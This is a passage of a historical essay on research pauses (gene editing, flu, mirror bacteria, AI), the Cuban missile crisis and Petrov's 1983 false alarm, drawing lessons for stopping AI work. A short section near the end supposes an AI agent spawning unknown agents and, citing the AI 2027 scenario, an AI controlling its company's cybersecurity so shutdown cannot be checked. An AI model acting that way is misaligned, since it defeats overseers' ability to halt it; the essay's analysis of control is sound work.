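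| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Do not use it to create children | 18 authors of the main call, then the summit's organisers | No end date | Broken by He Jiankui in 2018 | Continues, with laws in many countries |
| AI training, 2023 | Do not train systems stronger than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 people, but not the heads of the leading developers | Six months requested | No | It never began |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Do not create them | 38 scientists | No end date | No known breach | Continues, with a US funding ban |

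These cases can suggest why a pause holds or fails, but they cannot establish it. They are well-known episodes rather than a random sample, and pauses that researchers agreed to quietly, or proposals that nobody took up, might show a different pattern. Several possible causes also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

Having few participants did not guarantee that a pause would hold. In early 1939 only the French and Columbia groups were doing the decisive fission experiment, and Joliot's refusal was enough to end the plan to withhold results. In 2023 only a few companies could have trained a system beyond GPT-4, but the proposed pause did not happen. It seems to matter more that the people able to do the work were among those who agreed. Fouchier and Kawaoka had themselves made the flu viruses that spread between ferrets, and some of the scientists behind the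 mirror-life warning had wanted to build mirror cells. Most signatories of the AI letter had no frontier model to stop training. This explanation is partly circular, since people who sign a pause are usually willing to keep it. A company can avoid the need for others' agreement by acting alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next pretraining run in November 2026.

Visibility did not prevent breaches either. Joliot's group committed its breach openly, by publishing, and received credit instead of punishment. He Jiankui worked in secret and was punished only afterwards. Visibility probably matters more when each side would keep a pause only if its rivals did. Joliot's group did not trust the other laboratories to hold back their papers, but it could at least have checked by reading the journals. An AI company has no comparable way to learn what a competitor is training.

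Funders had power over the flu research. Kawaoka could not resume without NIH's approval even after the signatories ended their pause, and the 2014 funding pause did not depend on voluntary cooperation. But funders can only withhold their own money, and He Jiankui found other sources. The frontier AI companies of 2023 relied mainly on private investors and technology companies that wanted better models.

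Weak commercial interest may also have helped pauses hold. Joliot's hopes for nuclear power made being first valuable, while a ferret virus had no obvious market. Asimov's essay quotes Berg as saying that a meeting like Asilomar would now be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation", partly because economic self-interest has become so entangled with the science. Gene editing may be a test of this. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. In the cases here, weak commercial interest usually went with strong public funders, so the two effects are hard to separate.

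A stated end date is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pause to hold. The 60-day limit probably made the H5N1 pause easier for researchers to sign, and they then kept to the pause for much longer. The AI letter also proposed a time limit, but the limit made no difference. The mirror-life call has no end date, but scientists have apparently respected it for two years.

A distant hazard can make restraint harder or easier. Fermi and Joliot thought an atomic bomb was unlikely to be built for many years, so secrecy seemed a large sacrifice for little benefit. By the summer of 1940, with the war going badly, American physicists accepted secrecy. With mirror bacteria, the distance makes restraint easier. Ireland reports estimates that building one would take another 10 to 30 years, and the Carnegie Endowment sees little benefit in having one. Scientists who agree not to build one are therefore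 giving up very little at present, and the agreement has not yet been tested on anyone who is close to success and wants to continue.

The signatories of the H5N1 pause gave up more, because they stopped work they were already doing and thought important. Even so, *Nature* and *Science* published the two disputed papers in full during the pause, so Fouchier and Kawaoka received credit for their main results while they waited. The AI developers would have had to delay their next model, which was also their next product, without knowing whether their competitors were doing the same.

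## Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy and his advisers had less time to reconsider than the scientists who paused their own research, who had months or years. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Intelligence officers thought the missiles could be ready to fire within two weeks. Kennedy discussed them privately with a small group of advisers for six days before telling the public. He secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians can follow how the group changed its mind.

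Kennedy's group of advisers became known as the ExComm, short for the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Its main members were Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA director John McCone, Joint Chiefs chairman General Maxwell Taylor, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. Others attended some meetings. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists 18 people at the session of 19 October, including Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. The group could only advise Kennedy, who made the decision himself.

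### How bombing gave way to a blockade

On the first morning, Rusk described two broad courses. The United States could bomb the missiles without warning, or it could alert its allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and give him a chance to back down. McNamara said that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire and also had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible stores of warheads. He expected perhaps two or three thousand Cuban casualties. Taylor wanted complete surprise, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson also preferred to destroy the missiles. Towards the end of the transcript published by the JFK Library, Kennedy says "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles". He left open how much else to bomb and whether to invade. Bundy asked whether Kennedy had definitely ruled out a political approach.

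*Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, transcribed by Naftali and Zelikow, records that evening's discussion, in which McNamara suggested a blockade as an alternative to bombing. The navy would search ships for offensive weapons, aircraft would watch Cuba constantly, and Kennedy would threaten to attack the Soviet Union itself if anyone fired the missiles. After Kennedy left the room, McNamara admitted that the plan did not look very acceptable, and added, "But wait until you work on the others."

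McNamara complained that nobody had thought about what would follow an air strike. The smallest useful strike would take 50 to 100 sorties (flights by single aircraft), and afterwards, he asked, "what kind of a world do we live in?" The Joint Chiefs would rather have done nothing than launch a strike that small, because Cuba's surviving aircraft could then bomb the United States. Their own plan might need 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days, which McNamara thought would probably start an uprising in Cuba and draw the United States into an invasion. Robert Kennedy pointed out that the Soviets could bring in more missiles six months later, and McNamara replied that a blockade would have to follow any limited strike. If the United States would need a blockade in any case, the remaining decision was whether to bomb first. McNamara asked the State and Defense departments to write down the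 options and their likely consequences overnight.

Kennedy spent most of the next day campaigning in Connecticut, because cancelling the trip might have alerted the press, and his advisers met without him at the State Department. By 18 October, new photographs showed sites for missiles with about twice the range of those already found. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) shows that McNamara and the Chiefs at first took this as a reason to consider only a full invasion. But the discussion then moved away from an attack. McNamara estimated that an air strike would kill several hundred Soviet citizens and expected a strong Soviet response. Llewellyn Thompson, the group's expert on the Soviet Union, preferred a blockade, which he thought the Soviets were unlikely to resist if it had a legal basis. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, compared a strike without warning to Pearl Harbor.

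McNamara then compared the best result each course could bring. After an air strike, the United States would lose at least its missiles in Turkey and Italy, and its alliance might be divided. After a blockade, it would probably have to give up the same missiles, but by agreement and with the alliance intact. He now leaned towards the blockade.

West Berlin, a Western enclave inside East Germany, made the choice harder because the advisers thought Khrushchev might seize or blockade it in reply to almost anything they did in Cuba. NATO's plans for defending the city relied on nuclear weapons. Bundy argued that night for taking no action, because a Soviet reprisal against Berlin would divide the alliance and the United States would get the blame. The group was meeting in Kennedy's living quarters to avoid reporters, so he could not tape the discussion. In a summary he dictated afterwards, he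 said opinion had "obviously switched" during the day from a first strike to a blockade.

The Joint Chiefs had not switched, and when Kennedy met them on 19 October they still wanted a massive strike without warning. *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) quotes the objection that a blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". According to History News Network, Kennedy had come to tell the Chiefs his decision, not to consult them. He argued that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin".

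Kennedy then left for campaign speeches in the Midwest. Naftali and Zelikow report that before leaving he asked Bundy to keep the air strike open as an option and asked his brother to bring the group together. The advisers spent the day on rival plans, and the Office of the Historian's *October 1962* lists separate papers for a limited strike and a blockade. People may have spoken more freely without Kennedy, but the effect of his absences is harder to judge because his tape recorder was in the White House and the meetings he missed left a thinner record.

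On the afternoon of 20 October Kennedy read a speech Sorensen had drafted announcing a blockade and a paper from Bundy arguing for an air strike. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* record that Taylor, the Joint Chiefs and, with small variations, Dillon and McCone supported Bundy's paper. Two nights earlier Bundy had wanted to take no action, so he may have argued for a strike partly because Kennedy asked him to.

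McNamara presented the blockade and said it would be slow, cause political trouble at home and perhaps make the United States look weaker. But he said that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that the Soviets could fire the rest. Taylor answered that this was the last chance to hit the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them. Robert Kennedy suggested starting with a blockade and bombing only if work on the missiles continued.

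Kennedy was ready to begin a blockade while preparing to strike the missiles two or three days later, although he knew that more of them would be operational by then. The next day he checked the plan with the general who would command the strike. According to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the general said that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. This was much more hopeful than McNamara's estimate, but some missiles that could reach American cities would still survive. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because "blockade" sounded too much like an act of war.

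### The Turkish missiles on 27 October

The blockade kept new missiles out but could not remove those already in Cuba. On Saturday 27 October, the ExComm was considering a long, rambling letter in which Khrushchev offered to withdraw them if the United States promised never to invade. During the discussion, a second, more businesslike letter arrived, which Moscow radio had broadcast and which also demanded that America remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Historians now agree that Khrushchev wrote both letters, though for years people assumed that he had written the first alone and that his colleagues had forced the second on him. Between the two, he had read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that proposed trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey.

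Most of the ExComm wanted to answer Khrushchev's first letter and leave the missiles in Turkey out of the deal, because an open trade might look to NATO allies as if the United States were giving up their defences to protect itself. Kennedy kept returning to the trade. There were only 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, they were obsolete, and he thought Khrushchev would settle sooner if he could present their removal as a victory.

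Then the group learned that a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy had said earlier that he would respond to such an attack by striking the site responsible. He now decided against a strike because it would kill Soviet soldiers just as Khrushchev was offering a deal. He did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval.

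Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes the afternoon as "government by exhaustion". Many people worked on the reply to Khrushchev, though Kennedy's aides later credited Robert Kennedy with the idea of accepting the first letter and ignoring the second. They called this the "Trollope ploy", after a scene by the novelist Anthony Trollope in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. The reply promised only not to invade Cuba, but Kennedy answered the second letter privately.

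Kennedy ended the meeting at 7.45 p.m. and asked his brother and a few others to stay. He told them that he would offer to remove the Jupiters within four or five months, as long as the promise remained secret, and Robert Kennedy took the offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy also began preparing for a public exchange in case he needed one. The next morning, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, estimates that about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of the private deal, but Johnson was not one of them.

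Kennedy had already said on 18 October that removing the American missiles from Turkey was the only offer that would make sense to Khrushchev. Two days later Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed offering from the start to give up both the missiles and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Kennedy refused to give up the base but was willing to discuss Turkey later. After the crisis, he and his aides gave the press a story that portrayed Stevenson as the appeaser, although Kennedy had made much the same concession on the missiles.

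### What the advisers had wrong

The advisers relied on many mistaken beliefs. Most of the corrections in the table come from Dobbs and Morgan, and the one about hiding missiles comes from Naftali and Zelikow.

| What the advisers believed | What historians now think |
|---|---|
| There were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba | There were about 43,000, including combat troops |
| The nuclear warheads might not have arrived | The first shipload had arrived on 4 October |
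| The Soviet forces had no battlefield nuclear weapons | They had about 100 smaller warheads for use against an invasion |
| After a warning, the Soviets could quickly hide the missiles in the woods | Hiding them would have been difficult |
| On 24 October the navy was about to intercept ships carrying missiles | The ships had turned back more than a day earlier and were over 500 miles away |
| A freighter nearing the blockade probably carried missile fuel | It carried ammonia for a nickel plant, as CIA officials had already worked out |

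The first three errors made an invasion look much less dangerous than it was. American officials learned about the battlefield warheads only in 1992, when a Soviet general mentioned them at a conference in Havana. The belief about hiding the missiles favoured a surprise attack, because it made any warning seem risky. The group was therefore right to avoid an attack, but it did not know some of the best reasons to avoid one. Its members worried mainly about Berlin, their allies and the deaths of Soviet soldiers.

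Kennedy's advisers had come close to finding some of the warheads. On 16 October Marshall Carter, the deputy head of the CIA, called a guarded site at Bejucal the best candidate for a nuclear store. Analysts later dismissed it because it had only one security fence, while similar sites in the Soviet Union had several. After studying the original film and interviewing Soviet veterans, Dobbs concluded that Bejucal was one of the two main stores.

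The government was also partly responsible for the short deadline. On 10 September a small group led by Bundy had stopped direct U-2 flights over central Cuba for fear of losing a plane. The pause lasted five weeks, while the missiles were arriving. Morgan thinks a flight in mid-September might have found them and left more time for diplomacy.

The advisers' worst misunderstanding was probably about Khrushchev's motives. On the first evening, Kennedy said that putting missiles in Cuba was as if the United States had put missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous". "Well, we did, Mr. President," Bundy replied. McNamara had apparently told Kennedy about the missiles in Turkey that morning.

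Bernstein criticises the group for discussing Soviet motives only in fragments and mostly settling on Berlin. On the tapes, several members suggested that Khrushchev wanted to make up for having fewer long-range missiles, but nobody pursued the point or seriously considered that he might be protecting Cuba. Thompson predicted that Khrushchev would claim this, but only as an excuse. Yet the United States had backed a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and was running a secret sabotage campaign on the island. On the evening that Kennedy called Soviet behaviour a mystery, Bundy asked him about further sabotage, and they postponed only the laying of mines.

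Morgan thinks that protecting Cuba and narrowing the missile gap were Khrushchev's strongest motives, and that the Berlin explanation has almost disappeared. Bernstein still considers Berlin possible but finds the evidence weak. Misreading his motive mattered because, if Khrushchev feared for Cuba, a promise not to invade was an obvious thing to offer. On 18 October Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that he would once have given that promise if anyone had asked, but that the arms shipments had changed the situation. Ten days later the promise was part of the settlement.

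### The advisers, the president and Khrushchev

The best evidence that the ExComm's procedure improved Kennedy's choice comes from the first week of the crisis. If Kennedy had decided on 16 October, he would probably have bombed Cuba. After two days of comparing consequences, most of his advisers preferred a blockade. The psychologist Irving Janis later treated the group as a model of good decision-making.

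The sociologist David Gibson studied the advisers' conversations and was less impressed. According to Morgan's summary of his account, nobody could show that a blockade alone would remove the missiles. The group reached agreement partly by ceasing to discuss some of the risks, such as having to bomb operational missiles if the blockade failed, and its members also adjusted to the president's preference. The recording of 18 October supports the criticism of the blockade, since Robert Kennedy repeatedly asked McNamara whether the Soviets could go on building and McNamara admitted that they could. But the recording fits less well with the idea that the advisers were following the president, because Thompson argued for a blockade that morning while the president was still objecting that it would not be enough.

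The group also gave up on private diplomacy very early. Charles Bohlen, another Soviet expert, left a note urging Kennedy to write to Khrushchev before using force. McNamara and McCone feared that Khrushchev would draw them into talks while he finished the missiles, and others did not want to lose the advantage of surprise. Surprise mattered much less once they had chosen a blockade. That would have been a good time to reconsider Bohlen's advice, but Bernstein finds no sign that anyone pressed to do so.

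Kennedy's caution mattered most on 27 October, when most of his advisers would have sent Khrushchev a less generous offer. Dobbs argues that the outcome might have been very different under another president, and quotes Robert Kennedy's view that half a dozen of the advisers would very likely have led the world into catastrophe. Robert Kennedy's loyalty to his brother makes him a poor judge of this, but Johnson, the vice president, did favour an attack on the first day. So did Kennedy, whose public warnings in September had left him little room to do nothing. On the first evening of the crisis, he said he should have told the public that "we don't care" about missiles in Cuba. His caution might not have prevailed without the days of argument that followed.

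The crisis ended peacefully because Khrushchev gave way. Neither the procedure nor Kennedy's caution could remove the missiles, and Kennedy intended to bomb them and perhaps invade if the blockade failed. Khrushchev had turned his missile ships around early to avoid a clash with the American navy, and he had forbidden his forces to shoot down U-2s. His first letter offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade, before he had any assurance about Turkey. The loss of Anderson's plane, and a message in which Fidel Castro urged a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, then made him more anxious to settle. He also accepted a deal that kept his gains secret.

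This is the strongest explanation of the outcome, but Kennedy's choice still mattered. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to retreat before any Soviet soldiers had died. Dobbs allows that Khrushchev might also have backed down after an air strike, but retreating then would have been much harder.

### What secrecy bought and what it cost

Secrecy gave the advisers time to change their minds. On the first evening Edwin Martin, the State Department's head of Latin American affairs, warned that Kennedy would have to act at once if he announced the missiles. While the discussions stayed private, Bundy argued for doing nothing one night and presented the case for bombing two days later. Robert Kennedy raised the idea on 16 October of staging an incident as a pretext for war, but by the end of the week he proposed trying a blockade first.

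The same secrecy kept out people who might have objected. Kennedy limited the number of officials who knew, and America's allies had no part in the choice. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied to news of the blockade only on the day Kennedy announced it. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy said Macmillan's message contained the best argument for taking no action. He then asked for strong arguments to explain why the United States had to act.

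It also made factual mistakes harder to catch. Carter told the ExComm that intelligence analysts did not think missiles in Cuba would improve the Soviet position. Naftali and Zelikow note that the analysts had unanimously written the opposite. They had thought the missiles would be useful to the Soviets but that the Soviets would not risk deploying them. An analyst in the room could have corrected Carter immediately.

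On 27 October Kennedy promised to remove US missiles from Turkey, but he kept the promise secret from many of the people most likely to oppose it. The secrecy probably made a compromise easier to reach, but it also left those people and the public believing for about 25 years that he had won by standing firm. Bundy and Blight (1987) published that day's discussion in *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, using Bundy's own transcription of the tapes.

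By then the legend had influenced the Vietnam War. Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as secretary of defense, wrote that the lessons of the missile crisis had deeply influenced the war's architects. They expected carefully controlled escalation to work on North Vietnam as they thought it had worked on Khrushchev. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have been more willing to negotiate if he had known that Kennedy had made a deal.

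## What the leaders did not control in the Cuban missile crisis

By Saturday 27 October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way to end the crisis. That day Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission, an American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet submarine captain may have called for a nuclear torpedo. Neither leader had ordered any of this. Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about.

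Bernstein finds that nobody in the ExComm dwelt on the chance of a catastrophic error, and that its members usually assumed subordinates would understand and follow their orders.

### Two U-2 flights

On the night of 26 October, Fidel Castro persuaded Soviet generals in Cuba to switch on their air-defence radars, arguing that they could not "remain blind" when an American attack was coming. An American listening ship picked up the signals soon after midnight. Three U-2 flights planned for 27 October did not go ahead, but the Strategic Air Command still sent Major Rudolf Anderson over eastern Cuba. The National Security Archive (2008), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that another American plane later detected the radars that guide missiles to a target but could not warn Anderson.

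Anderson flew over Soviet nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo Bay. General Leonid Garbuz, the deputy commander of Soviet forces in Cuba, recalled saying that the photographs must not reach the Pentagon. General Stepan Grechko, who commanded the air defences, tried several times to reach their superior, General Issa Pliyev. According to the sociologist Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), Pliyev had ordered them not to fire without his confirmation, but he had fallen ill. They could not reach Moscow in time either, and Grechko said that they should take responsibility themselves.

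Two missiles hit the plane at 6.20 p.m. Moscow time, about 11.20 a.m. in Washington. Garbuz remembered that Pliyev had more than once asked the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer.

The *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), written the next morning, gave the officers' reason for firing but did not mention that they had acted alone. That afternoon, the *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962) rebuked Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, only for being "too hasty" when an agreement was emerging. In Washington, many of Kennedy's advisers had taken the attack for a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin.

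The second U-2 was sent to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests near the North Pole, a mission unrelated to Cuba. Dobbs (2008) reconstructs the flight in an excerpt from *One Minute to Midnight*. Captain Charles Maultsby left Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time, steering by the stars, but the northern lights dazzled him. At 11.59 a.m. he crossed into Soviet airspace, more than a thousand miles off course. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down but could not climb high enough.

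The Strategic Air Command could follow the Soviet pursuit of Maultsby by intercepting air-defence signals. It hesitated to tell him where he was, because doing so might have revealed that it could read those signals. A navigator in Alaska separately worked out that Maultsby had to be far to the west, because the sun was rising in Alaska and Maultsby could not see it.

Two American F-102 fighters took off to protect Maultsby. Earlier that week, technicians had replaced their conventional missiles with nuclear ones, which was standard procedure at that level of alert. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot flew alone and could fire by pressing a few buttons. One of them, not long out of flight school, wondered what he would do if he met a Soviet fighter. He did not meet one. Maultsby, nearly out of fuel, glided back to Alaska and landed at 2.25 p.m.

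McNamara did not hear about Maultsby's U-2 flight until 1.41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had entered Soviet airspace. He then learned that another U-2 had left on the same route, and recalled it. "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. This was unfair to Maultsby, because no one had ordered the flights to stop. They were routine, and no one at the Strategic Air Command had thought of suspending them. The political scientist Graham Allison later built a model of government decisions around such routines. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

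Other American activities could have caused similar alarm. Bernstein lists a test launch of a long-range missile from California and an order, sent over open radio channels, that put American forces on alert one step short of nuclear war.

### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo among its weapons. The American navy hunted them without knowing about the nuclear torpedoes. Navy ships dropped practice depth charges to make the submarines surface. These were loud but too weak to sink a submarine. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal a few days earlier, but Glaeser thinks it very unlikely that this reached the captains, who could not receive radio messages under water. Some of the explosions were also louder than the navy had intended. According to the National Security Archive, a lieutenant on the destroyer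 nearest to B-59 later admitted that his crew, annoyed at having only practice charges, had packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes.

In the popular account, Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, then prevented a nuclear war. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, as saying in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". History Hit's *Vasili Arkhipov* gives a typical version, in which the captain, Valentin Savitsky, needed Arkhipov's approval to launch the torpedo and the two argued over whether to fire.

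The witnesses' accounts are less tidy. The two fullest are the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* and a 1997 talk by Arkhipov, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. The National Security Archive (2022) summarises the others.

| Witness | Where he was | What he said happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of the radio-intercept group | On board | While B-59 was still submerged, Savitsky ordered an officer to make the nuclear torpedo ready. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface |
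| Vasili Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | After B-59 surfaced, an American plane blinded them with searchlights and fired its guns. Savitsky could have dived and assumed that war had begun, but they soon saw that the plane was firing past them |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not on board | After B-59 surfaced, Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back |
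| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, officers of B-59 | On board, but not on the tower | Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo |

Orlov and Ketov disagree about more than the place. In Orlov's version, Savitsky summoned the torpedo officer and gave him the order in person, but the National Security Archive accepts that the order never reached the officer. Savitsky may have lost his temper twice, or the witnesses may have placed one outburst at different moments. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that other submarine commanders doubted that Savitsky ever gave such an order.

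Arkhipov was best placed to know what happened, but he left out his own role and never described an order to use the nuclear torpedo. He had a motive to play the incident down, because he was angry about a 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's story and considered the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The commanders had also left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962.

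None of these witnesses describes a veto. In Orlov's version, the captain consulted Arkhipov and one other person, and in Ketov's, Arkhipov pointed out a mistake. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive has said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to launch, so Arkhipov may still have had the power to refuse. The standing instruction that he quoted does not settle whether he did, because it covered only conventional weapons, which captains could use on orders from the head of the navy or if their submarine was attacked.

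We know from American ships' logs that the navy dropped practice charges and that B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo but did not fire it. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, since three men who were on board said so, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. Nobody knows how close the crew came to firing. Arkhipov saved the world only if Savitsky would otherwise have fired the torpedo and the fighting would then have spread. McNamara later thought that the United States would certainly have answered a nuclear attack on its forces with nuclear weapons, which makes it easier to believe that the fighting would have spread.

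Conditions on board the submarine would have impaired anyone's judgement. Orlov remembered temperatures of 45 to 50 °C and officers on duty fainting one after another. Savitsky could not contact Moscow, and the crews learned about the crisis from snatches of American public radio. When they got home, an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive." In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) concludes that bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

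### The warheads Washington missed

The Soviet Union had also sent 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use against an invasion force or the base at Guantánamo. According to the National Security Archive (2013), 80 were for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 for bombers. Another 60 were for the longer-range missiles that had caused the crisis, though 24 of those never left their ship. This adds up to 158 nuclear weapons, the same total that Kristensen and Norris give in *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

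American analysts saw a Luna launcher in photographs as early as 25 October but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. They also mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal-defence weapons. Dobbs reports that Soviet troops moved some of these missiles to a firing position 15 miles from Guantánamo at dawn on 27 October.

As far as historians know, nobody in Cuba could fire the longer-range missiles without codes from Moscow. The tactical weapons had no such lock, so the dispute is about who had permission to use them. On 8 September the defence ministry drafted an order allowing Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, to use them against an American attack if he could not contact Moscow. Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed it. But General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders the same authority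 orally before they left, and other Soviet veterans agreed. Others hold that Pliyev never had this authority during the crisis.

Two telegrams bear on whether the Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. On 22 October Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion, but excluded the missile division and all the nuclear warheads from that order. Five days later he wrote, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive takes the second telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow was evidently worried that the commanders thought they could use the weapons. But the word "confirm" suggests that Malinovsky was repeating an existing ban, and the order of 22 October fits that reading. The commanders may have left Moscow with oral permission,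 but by the last week of October they no longer had it.

The ban might not have mattered much during an invasion. Pliyev's troops were able to fire the weapons without permission, and American bombing could have cut them off from Moscow. Garbuz and Grechko had just shown that Soviet generals might act on their own when they could not reach their superiors. The National Security Archive concludes that the troops would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo.

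Kennedy did not know about these warheads, so the settlement of 28 October did not mention them. Moscow at first planned to leave them in Cuba, and in November Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining weapons. Then Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire at low-flying American planes, and Mikoyan realised that Moscow could not control its ally. He told Castro that the transfer of nuclear weapons was prohibited by an "unpublished law", which he had probably invented. The last warheads left on 1 December, almost five weeks after the settlement that most people thought had ended the crisis.

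### Why leaders lose control of deployed forces

Glaeser argues that these incidents were predictable results of sending forces into the field, and that calling them accidents hides this. In peacetime, soldiers mostly follow regulations, because their superiors are watching and the telephones work. Once they expect to fight, they worry more about surviving and completing their mission, and they listen to the officer beside them more than to a distant headquarters. They also fall back on their training. Soviet air-defence crews had learned that bombers usually follow a reconnaissance plane. On 27 October, they had also just spent a sleepless night expecting an invasion.

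These units also have to be able to fire before they have permission to. A submarine may be out of contact when war begins, so it has to leave port with working weapons. If a headquarters kept tighter control, an enemy could disable the whole force by destroying that headquarters. Kennedy and Khrushchev also each believed that the other controlled his own forces, so either could mistake a local commander's act for the other's decision and order a response.

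This explains the shooting down of Anderson's plane well, and the B-59 incident if Savitsky did call for the torpedo. It fits Maultsby's flight less closely, because the danger there came from a navigation error and a schedule that nobody had cancelled, not from a local commander taking the initiative. Glaeser also imagines Soviet officers firing their longer-range missiles without orders, before American bombs could destroy them. That seems unlikely if the officers needed codes from Moscow.

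Local judgement also seems to have reduced the danger at times. Arkhipov seems to have calmed his captain. Glaeser also describes a launch order that an American missile crew on Okinawa appears to have received by mistake that night. The local commander noticed that it did not match the alert level and questioned it, and his superiors withdrew it. Glaeser accepts that nobody can know in advance whether people at the centre or people on the spot will judge better. McNamara eventually concluded that leaders cannot manage such crises and so must avoid them.

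### What a vote to stop would reach

Glaeser mentions AI only briefly. He writes that perfect control would require people to behave like automatons. Using AI moves a military in that direction, but leaves it dependent on algorithms derived from past experience.

The Cuban case also suggests, though it cannot prove, that a committee's vote to stop using an AI system affects only the work that the company knows about and is able to halt. A training run scheduled last week will start on time unless somebody remembers to cancel it, just as the second U-2 took off for the North Pole. An AI agent with a broad instruction and access to the company's computers may keep carrying out that instruction and start other agents that no committee member has heard of.

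AI's speed would make this worse. McNamara learned about Maultsby after 102 minutes. *AI 2027* imagines 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each working at fifty times human speed. In 102 minutes, each copy would do about three and a half days of work.

An AI company is better placed than Kennedy was in one respect, because it can cut the power to its own data centres, while he could not call off a Soviet submarine. But cutting the power works only if every copy of the system is in those data centres and staff can check that without relying on the system. OpenBrain could not easily have checked this independently, because Agent-4 was running its cybersecurity. For a committee's vote to take effect, the company would need to have a list of everything its AI systems were running, and a tested way to stop each item, before the committee met.

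## Petrov and the false missile alarm of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov had to tell his superiors whether to trust a computer's warning of an American missile attack. He had no weapons but could reach his superiors by telephone, unlike several officers in the Cuban crisis who had nuclear weapons and no way to contact their command.

### The satellites and the sunlight

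Soviet radars could detect incoming warheads only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. A satellite could roughly double that warning time by detecting a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. The Soviet satellites, called Oko ("Eye"), took turns watching the American missile fields from high above northern Europe. American satellites looked down at the Earth, but Oko looked sideways at its edge, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that this angle was also meant to prevent false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would have to pass through a lot of air before reaching the sensor.

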